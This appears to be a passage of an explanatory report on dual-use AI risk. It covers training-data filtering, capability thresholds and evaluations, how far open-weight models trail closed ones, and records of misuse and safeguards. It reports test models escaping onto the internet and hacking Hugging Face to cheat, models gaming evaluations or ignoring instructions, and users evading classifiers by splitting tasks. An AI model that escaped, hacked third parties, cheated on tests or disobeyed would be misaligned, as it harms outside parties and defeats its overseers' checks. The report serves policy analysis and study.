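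The team trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. This difference grew with model size, as it had for language. At 3 billion parameters, however, most of the loss was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and performance on the family that includes influenza hardly fell. Retraining the largest model on the missing proteins fully restored its language-modelling performance for $47 to $79 of computing.

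In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical text from the training data of language models with up to about 1 billion parameters. They then retrained the models on PubMed, a collection of biomedical literature. After only 100,000 tokens, the largest filtered model predicted PubMed text as well as an unfiltered one.

Glarou and Jaggi found a way to make the removed knowledge harder to restore by retraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that changed the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. Their largest model then needed 2.1 million tokens of retraining to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. The method worked better on larger models and did little harm to general performance. Earlier, O'Brien and colleagues had tried to strengthen their filter by training on deliberately false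 biology, but this added no clear protection and often made the models better at the test.

The next table compares the retraining tests.

| Experiment | Model and subject removed | Retraining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters, risky biology | 305 million tokens | Lasted over ten times longer than later safeguards |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million, all biology | 85 to 92 million tokens | Caught up with an ordinary model |
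| Roland and colleagues | 800 million, four subjects | 0.5 million tokens per subject | GRAM held up about as well as filtering |
| Jin and colleagues | 35 billion, risky biology | 250 million tokens on other subjects | Rose from 32 to 63 per cent; originally 83 |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion, medicine | 0.1 million tokens after filtering, 2.1 million with their method | Caught up with an unfiltered model |
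| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion, viral proteins | $47 to $79 of computing | Caught up with an unfiltered model |

The budgets differ by a factor of thousands, and the tests differ too. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had learned medicine from educational web pages, not PubMed. A filtered model that trains directly on PubMed may catch up quickly because it learns how biomedical papers are written, even if it still knows less medicine. Their own results suggest this, since models trained with their method were still worse than filtered ones at answering medical questions after catching up on PubMed text. O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to specialist questions, which are closer to what an attacker would want. Their result is probably the best available guide to risky biology, but no other team appears to have repeated it at the same scale with the same test.

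A well-funded laboratory could easily meet any of these budgets. An individual might find retraining harder, mostly because they would have to collect the right text and check that the retrained model's answers are correct. Someone who can do that for advanced virology may not need much help from the model. Filtering therefore seems most useful against people with little expertise, whom a capable model would otherwise help most. But that protection ends once an expert publishes a retrained copy.

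### Separating facts from skills

Filtering works best on facts that appear in few documents. O'Brien and colleagues contrast these facts with propensities, such as a tendency to write abusive text or comply with harmful requests. Other researchers had filtered toxic text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be abusive, so there is no small set of documents to remove. The results so far fit this hypothesis.

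Cybersecurity is a harder case because finding software flaws and programming require overlapping skills. A model can learn the name of a famous flaw from a few documents, but how programs work from almost any code, so there is no small set of documents to remove either.

GRAM and REX were both tested on cybersecurity, but the experiments don't show that either method solves this problem. Roland and colleagues used academic papers on security, networks, cryptography and operating systems, and measured how well the model predicted similar text. Their separate code module held Lisp, an uncommon programming language, while the core learned from code in other languages. Jin and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. After removing knowledge from their models, they tested general knowledge, common sense, arithmetic and the ability to follow instructions, but not programming.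 Removing cybersecurity knowledge did lower Gemma 4's score on school-level mathematics problems from 71 to 54 per cent, although ordinary fine-tuning reversed most of the drop.

Neither team therefore tested whether a model can lose its ability to hack and remain a good programmer. Testing this would require removing material on attacking software from a capable model's training, then testing the model on real programming tasks and realistic attacks. If it got worse at both, or at neither, the separation would have failed. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible when abilities overlap substantially. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes this as a deeper open problem for both filtering and GRAM.

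Even in biology, a model may be able to work out some of what its developer removed. Maiwald and colleagues found that their protein models that had never trained on viral proteins still got better at predicting the effects of viral mutations as the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They improved about 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered models did, though the margin of error was wide (13 to 60 per cent). Some of the rules that govern viral proteins also apply to other proteins, so the models could learn them from those.

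A language model that is good at reasoning might do something similar with chemistry or cell biology. O'Brien and colleagues could not test this well, because their models were small by current standards and had not been trained as assistants or to solve long problems. The question becomes more important as models improve, because a filtered model will still lack the removed facts but may be better at reasoning from others.

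The small size of most of these models also limits what researchers can measure. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested a method that removes words and phrases instead of whole documents, which keeps more of the harmless text. It used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the researchers couldn't afford to train models large enough to show real dangerous capabilities. Glarou and Jaggi used medicine too. Neither medical knowledge nor multiple-choice scores are a good measure of practical laboratory skills. An experiment can therefore show that a model lacks a body of knowledge without showing how much harder an attack has become.

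### Use in released models

Some developers already filter the training data of models they release. Maiwald and colleagues mention two open biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and ESM3-open's developers left out many viral proteins. Other researchers later improved some of Evo 2's dual-use capabilities by fine-tuning it on some of the missing viral genomes.

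Less is known about filtering in general-purpose models. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content from training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much of it there was or how they checked the result. More recent documents can be just as general. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future training.

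A developer that filtered dangerous biology out of its training data could make a stronger case for publishing its weights than one that relies on refusals, but only if outsiders can check the claim. They can test the published model for the missing knowledge and try to restore it. But without a comparable unfiltered model, they can't easily tell whether it does badly on these tests because of the filter or because it is weak overall. O'Brien and colleagues published both their filtered and unfiltered models for this reason, but a company could hardly do the same if its unfiltered model were dangerous.

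No released model uses GRAM yet. Anthropic had not used it in any production version of Claude when it described the method in July 2026, and was not sure it ever would.

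## Capability tests: which models count as dangerous, and how far open models trail

Developers can't yet reliably remove a dangerous ability from a model, so they have to measure that ability before deciding who may use the model. Many large developers now do this under published policies, which Zhang describes as nested if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has crossed a capability threshold, the developer must apply the safeguards that its policy lists for that threshold. These policies can separate dangerous models from benign ones only if the tests can show when a model has crossed a threshold.

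### How developers set their thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes an obstacle that currently keeps attackers from scaling up, for example by running whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, essential systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one. In September 2026 it classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical and restricted access to the model's strongest cyber functions.

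Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. CB-2 covers help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes, and the people helped may be a well-equipped team with its own experts. The thresholds therefore depend on who is getting help as well as on the model, because a model that helps a novice a great deal may add nothing to the work of a state laboratory.

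No test score corresponds exactly to "significantly help". Zhang lists three main kinds of evidence: automated tests, attempts by experts to get harmful help from the model, and trials that compare people working with and without it. Company staff then judge whether the results fit the threshold's description. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI's models scored 27 per cent in hacking contests in August 2025 and 76 per cent in November. Even then, OpenAI said only that some of its upcoming models might reach High.

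A later test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is closer to OpenAI's description of Critical. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI built a simulated company network with no planted route for an attacker, and told the models only to gain administrative control of part of it. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

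This is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra can do something its predecessor can't, but the network was easier to attack than a well-run real one. Nobody was watching it for intruders, one important Windows protection was off, and a configuration mistake let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

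Showing that a model is below a threshold is harder than showing that it is above one, because it may have failed only because the testers used poor prompts or gave up too soon. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That same month, Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. It added that ruling out the next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible". This uncertainty is a bigger problem for open-weight developers, who have to resolve it before they publish a model.

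### Why one model can get very different scores

METR, the non-profit that reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, measures a model's "time horizon". It times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to the model, and estimates how long a task can be before the model fails more than half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if it counted attempts involving cheating as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. If a regulator had set a threshold at 40 hours, whether the model exceeded it would have depended on how METR counted those attempts.

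Neither way of counting is clearly right. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it might have done it if cheating had been impossible. The choice is especially hard in cybersecurity, where finding a loophole in the scoring program is itself a kind of hacking.

Models can also score well by remembering answers. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In some runs this code gave the model an early clue, and in others it only supported something the model had already found. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after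 Irregular told it not to. Irregular had also seen closed models use remembered code. A model that finds flaws this way may do worse on a company's private software, which it has never seen.

Small changes to a test can also affect scores. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Z.ai's previous model on mathematics using a prompt that Z.ai had recommended. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 5 to 10 per cent lower without that prompt. An evaluator who didn't know about the prompt would have underestimated the model.

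The number of attempts can matter even more. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed all the steps in one of ten attempts. Whether K3 can carry out the attack depends on how many failed attempts the attacker can tolerate. If its true success rate is 10 per cent, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and 22 attempts would raise this to 90 per cent. But ten attempts are too few to estimate the true rate well, because one success in ten is statistically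 compatible with a rate below 1 per cent or above 40 per cent.

A model's abilities can also grow after the tests. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said the model had the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the training that follows pre-training. noze's *Four figures on GLM-5.3 and the security benchmarks it is evaluated on* (2026) quotes the announcement. Japan's AI Safety Institute later found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). GLM-5.2's weights were already public by then, so another group with enough skill and computing power might have made similar gains from them. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 as released would not have shown that such gains were possible.

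This is another reason for worst-case tests like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues recommend such tests for open models, and they also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to a model's training, tools or form of release. But an open-weight developer can't test variants that other people make and don't share.

### Whether a high score means real help

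Most capability tests measure what a model does by itself or how well it answers questions. Governments are more worried about what a person can do with it. Hong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with access to AI models or with only the internet. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus from genetic material. The researchers who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

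In the group with AI, 5.2 per cent (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent (about five people) of those with only the internet. The difference is far too small to suggest that AI made participants worse, but the trial was also too small to show that AI made no difference. A rough calculation from these numbers gives a margin of error from about nine percentage points worse with AI to about six points better. The trial would have needed around 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting even a doubling of the success rate.

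The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded compared with 55 per cent of the other group. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have helped modestly with individual steps without helping people complete the whole sequence.

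The result is a reason not to treat high scores on written biology questions as a measure of practical danger. It fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that laboratory skill is the harder part. But developers have since released much stronger models, and no one appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. The trial also tested novices, so it has little bearing on Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which is about helping people who already have experts.

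In cybersecurity the gap between a test and an attack is narrower, though it remains, because a model can carry out much of an attack itself. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) discusses an experiment in which the research institute Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could copy files from the computer of anyone who visited it in the Firefox browser. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the site. Lambert, who has long written in support of open models, had argued a few weeks earlier that GLM-5.3 was about as capable as Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview and that little had visibly changed in the month after its release. By the end of October, after a wave of serious software flaws came to light, he largely stood by this but was "nervous about it". A month without visible damage is weak evidence of safety, since attackers need time to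 learn to use a new model and victims may not notice a break-in.

### How far open models trail

The strongest models have usually been closed, so researchers measure how long open models take to catch up. They give both kinds of model the same tests, find the earlier closed model whose results are closest to the new open model's, and count the months between the two releases. In July 2026, AISI published its first public estimate of this lag for cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

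The estimate is based on two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking cryptography, with five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the longer simulated network attacks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind closed models on the short tasks and further behind on The Last Ones. AISI had more confidence in the short-task results because there were many more short tasks.

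AISI thought it had probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it hadn't tried to get the best possible performance out of them. It also warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. It did not claim that open models would catch up as quickly with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that were among the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen.

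Further estimates support the warning about other abilities. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 about four months behind in cybersecurity, but about six months behind overall. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general capability, on which the best open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. Its newer cybersecurity estimate, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. So CAISI found open models closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than in general, and Epoch AI found the reverse. They tested different models on different tasks, which could probably produce a difference of two or three months.

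| Estimate | Open models | Ability | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All tested abilities | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
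| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

GLM-5.3 is the first real test of whether open models could match the capability jumps of April 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because of its hacking ability. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote at the end of September that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete attacks on software by itself. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, just over four months before GLM-5.3.

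Part of the evidence comes from ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On another Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none.

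Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting dangerous models, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Its finding that GLM-5.3 is unusually capable has independent support: Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI had already ranked it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The claim that it resembles Mythos Preview is less certain. On Barry's broader measure, GLM-5.3 was level with the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared. An open model may match a closed one at building browser attacks but trail it at other kinds of hacking.

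The apparent gap also depends on how hard the test is. In late 2026 the testing company Vals compared a restricted OpenAI model with an open DeepSeek model on two simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that the OpenAI model met about 81 per cent of the objectives and DeepSeek 73 per cent. In the harder scenario, which required getting from one company's network into another's, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek 21. A test that both models nearly complete can't show how far apart they are. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent and Mythos Preview 99.5, but on ExploitBench they scored 21 and 57.

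Price also makes the comparison harder. AISI estimated that one long attempt at attacking a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, the closed model. The extra attempts help if DeepSeek sometimes succeeds, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

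Much less is known about biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and cyber tasks. This single, imprecise estimate isn't enough to forecast when open models will reach a threshold such as CB-2.

### What the lag means for a fixed line

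Suppose a closed model first reached a given level of cyber ability on 1 September 2026, the day OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical. If AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months held, open models would reach that level between 1 January and 1 April 2027. Other estimates of the lag give somewhat different dates.

| Lag | When open models would reach the level |
|---|---|
| 4 months (Epoch AI, general) | 1 January 2027 |
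| 4 to 7 months (AISI, cyber) | 1 January to 1 April 2027 |
| 6 to 7 months (Barry, cyber) | 1 March to 1 April 2027 |
| 6 to 10 months (AISI, cyber, 2025 models) | 1 March to 1 July 2027 |

These dates are only illustrations. OpenAI's announcement shows when the company made its decision, but the model may have had the ability earlier. An open model could also match GPT-6 Astra's scores on AISI's short tasks without meeting OpenAI's description of Critical. And the lag depends on what developers publish. If Chinese companies kept their strongest models closed, as Alibaba did with its newest flagship, the lag could become much longer even if those companies fell no further behind.

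Tse and colleagues argue that open models need lower thresholds than closed ones, because anyone can modify them and their developers can't deny anyone access. If a government accepted this, the relevant date might come sooner, because an open model would reach its threshold before it caught up with the closed model.

Even if the estimate is wrong by several months, a fixed line offers only temporary protection. Under closed release, a developer can limit a dangerous ability to users it trusts, but this stops working well once others can download an equivalent model. A government can stop its own companies from publishing weights above the line, but not companies in other countries. In both cases, more models cross the line every month, including smaller and cheaper ones. Eventually most new models will be above it, and it will no longer identify the few that need special attention.

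The lag between closed and open models can still be valuable. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar ones without safeguards. A few months may be enough to find and fix many serious software flaws, but preparing a whole population for a new virus in that time is much harder, so the same lag could be nearly useless in biology. A government could also raise the capability threshold at which it counts models as dangerous once defences had improved, but it would need evidence that they had.

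### Marginal risk and the problem of small steps

If a line will soon be out of date, a developer can ask how much a particular release would add to existing risk. Zhang credits this idea, called marginal risk, to a 2024 paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They proposed that anyone who claims an open model is dangerous should identify the threat, describe the risk and defences that exist without the model, and then show how much risk the model adds and how easily society could defend against that added risk. They applied this test to earlier studies of misuse and found that most had left out some steps. The trial by Hong and colleagues does supply a baseline, because its comparison group had access to the internet.

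Tse and colleagues applied the idea to release decisions in a framework published in November 2026. They consider an open model's added risk minimal if the model only offers what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. Under the framework, a model that exceeds the best closed models needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, a model that matches them needs standard tests, and a model well below them needs only light measures. Z.ai co-wrote the framework, and its own models would benefit from the lighter treatment whenever they were well below the best closed models.

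Under this scale, as under DeepSeek's policy and the EU's reference to the most advanced models, a model can come to qualify for lighter measures without becoming less dangerous. Tse and colleagues partly avoid this problem by also setting fixed "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes, which suspend a release however strong the competition is.

The answer also depends heavily on the baseline. GLM-5.3 added little or no ability beyond what Mythos Preview already had. But Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so GLM-5.3 added a great deal to what an ordinary criminal could use. For misuse, the relevant baseline is what attackers could already use, because a closed model they can't get doesn't help them.

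A more serious objection is that many small increases can add up to a large one, which was also Wallace and colleagues' worry when they tested gpt-oss. Imagine that a government permits any release that raises the expected yearly damage from AI misuse by no more than 5 per cent over its current level. After n such releases, the damage could have grown by a factor of

(1.05)^n

Fifteen releases would be enough to double it, even if each passed the test. Something like this may already have happened in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored 24 per cent on ExploitBench in the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent in July but never achieved a complete takeover of the target. GLM-5.3, released in August, did so in about an eighth of its attempts. The GLM-5.3 result comes from Anthropic, whose method may have differed, so the exact increases aren't comparable.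 But each model looked like a fairly modest advance on the last, and within about two months open models went from no complete takeovers in such a test to roughly Mythos Preview's rate.

Tse and colleagues accept the objection and reply that developers should periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed the appropriate threshold. They also point out that society's defences change between releases, so the increases don't simply add up if companies fix the flaws one model can find before the next model arrives. This is a good reply when defenders keep pace, but someone has to check that each time.

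Another answer is to measure every release from a fixed starting point, such as the open models available in January 2026, and limit the total increase. That would stop small steps from passing unnoticed. But the developer whose model reached the limit would have to withhold that model even if it added almost nothing beyond a rival's model released the month before, which people could still download.

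## Records of deployed models under closed and open release

Records of deployed models show some of what people have done with them and how well developers could respond, while capability tests estimate what people could do. Most of the public records come from developers of closed models, because they run the models themselves and can see the requests.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

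In June 2026 Anthropic released the same model under two names. It made Claude Fable 5 generally available and offered Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Fable comes with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect possible misuse and stop the main model from answering. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic informs the user. Mythos does not have the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on.

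Fable and Mythos are an example of tiered access, which works only under closed release. They have the same weights, so publishing one model's weights would also publish the other's.

Anthropic reported that, on average, fewer than 5 per cent of sessions triggered Fable's classifiers. The rate varies widely between users. Someone who writes business reports may never notice the classifiers, but a biologist gets the weaker model for most questions about biology. Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were too broad, and used an example from gene therapy to explain its caution. Its Mythos-class models were better than specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a harmless virus's shell, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for this. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

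Most of the evidence that Fable's safeguards work comes from tests around its launch. Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on many different requests, and nobody found one in more than 1,000 hours. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them so slow and costly that it can catch people before they use one at scale. It therefore keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, which reduces their privacy.

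OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical for cybersecurity. The version it began releasing in September 2026 refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. It planned to offer less restrictive safeguards to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak.

A closed developer can also withdraw a model from everyone. On 12 June, days after Fable's launch, the US Commerce Department restricted Fable and Mythos because it feared China and other countries could use them against American interests. Kundu reports in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* that Anthropic then disabled public access to both models worldwide and later restored it. The withdrawal cut off every customer using Fable for ordinary work, whereas a company running an open model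 on its own machines would have kept its access.

### What monitoring caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include hacking, fraud, surveillance and weapons development. Anthropic chose them because they were notable or new, so they are not a sample of typical misuse.

Five cases involve biology. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such work could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. The applicants presented themselves as civilians but planned to do the research at a military institute. Anthropic investigated and found that the request had come through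 a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude.

In another case, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's stronger models would have blocked this work, so the researcher did all of it on two of its weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimated that these models gave limited, mostly clerical help. This suggests that safeguards on the strongest models can reduce harm even when a determined user stays on the service, though only Anthropic has seen the conversations.

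The classifiers did much less in the other three cases. In about an hour, a user had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application about the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers let it through because the research was about weakening a virus. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins that could become either medicines or weapons. Anthropic had designed its classifiers to keep novices away from known biological weapons, not to judge new compounds. It concluded that a classifier can't identify a user's intentions in such technical work, and that the most advanced biological capabilities can be offered safely only to trusted users. Narayanan and Kapoor had made much the same argument about the limits of the information available to a model.

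The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* referred to several "potential plots". Anthropic made a weaker claim: it called the people involved working scientists and did not say they meant harm. It also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science. The cases are therefore evidence that scientists evade access controls to do dual-use research with Claude, but not that anyone has used it to build a biological weapon.

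The evidence of harmful intent is much clearer in hacking. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had manipulated its programming tool Claude Code to try to break into roughly thirty organisations around the world. It had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and was highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, according to a Gizmodo article summarised by the fact-checking site Lenz. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen every kind of attacker it investigated use AI agents in this way, including lone individuals. One group, which it linked to Russian espionage, had agents test its malicious software against security products and rewrite it until the products no longer detected it.

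Anthropic also found a Chinese company that ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played about 4,700 invented people. At least 25,000 real people talked to them over two weeks and paid for more messages. Each conversation looked like ordinary role play, so Anthropic could uncover the fraud only by looking across accounts, not by checking single requests.

Monitoring works only where the developer switches it on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, between May 2025 and April 2026, the company's classifiers for biological weapons did not cover about 50,000 contractors who talked to its models to provide feedback for training. These contractors had some of the freedom that open weights give everyone, even though the models were closed. Outside vendors vetted them, and many of these vendors couldn't have screened out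 even the less skilled attackers that Anthropic's CB-1 threshold is about. The article doesn't show that any contractor misused the access.

### How long a ban lasts

After discovering the chikungunya research, Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that hid users' locations, and alerted other developers and governments. The platform's operator returned within days, and within weeks had changed the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models from other developers. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the operator had described the task as fixing excessive refusals.

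Other users also had alternatives ready. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests, but some got through, partly because the group hid its purpose and divided the work between sessions. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. By the time Anthropic banned it, the group had built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

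Criminals can also use other people's accounts, in which case checking who owns the account doesn't help much. Hackers linked to the ShinyHunters group, which steals data and demands money not to publish it, stole one company's access key for AI services and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Bans still have some value because they slow users down and can interrupt an operation at an important moment, and because investigators can warn victims. But a ban from one service doesn't take away an ability that the user can get from another service or an open model. Its effect depends on how good the alternatives are, and open models have been catching up with closed ones.

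### When a developer's own agents broke out

The best-known incident of 2026 involved no malicious customer. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for solutions that would let them cheat on the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intrusion reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face stopped the attack and found no sign of tampering with the models it hosts for the public.

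Closed release didn't prevent this, because it restricts what outsiders can do with a model, and here the danger came from inside the developer. The developer had monitoring, staff and sole possession of the weights, but its models still attacked another company. An open model could do the same if its user gave it similar tools and a similar task.

The incident also showed that closed models' safeguards can block defenders. Hugging Face needed to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, so its investigators sent real attack commands to closed models for analysis. The safeguards blocked these requests because the commands looked the same whether an attacker or a defender sent them. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The investigators switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own computers. They finished in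 hours what would normally have taken days, and this analysis sent no stolen passwords or other sensitive data outside the company.

Hugging Face didn't treat this as an argument against safeguards on closed models. It advised defenders to have a capable model of their own tested and ready before an attack. Trusted access to a model such as Mythos could also meet this need, but only if the developer has approved the defender in advance. Hugging Face also had computers that could run a large model, and a school or small hospital might not.

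### Copying through distillation

Others can copy some of a closed model's capabilities without obtaining its weights. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and of training their own models on the answers. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports that Anthropic, in a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, accused people affiliated with Alibaba of holding a further 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

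Anthropic's September report contains much larger numbers. The periods differ, so the last column of the table gives the daily average for each total.

| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Alleged exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
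| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

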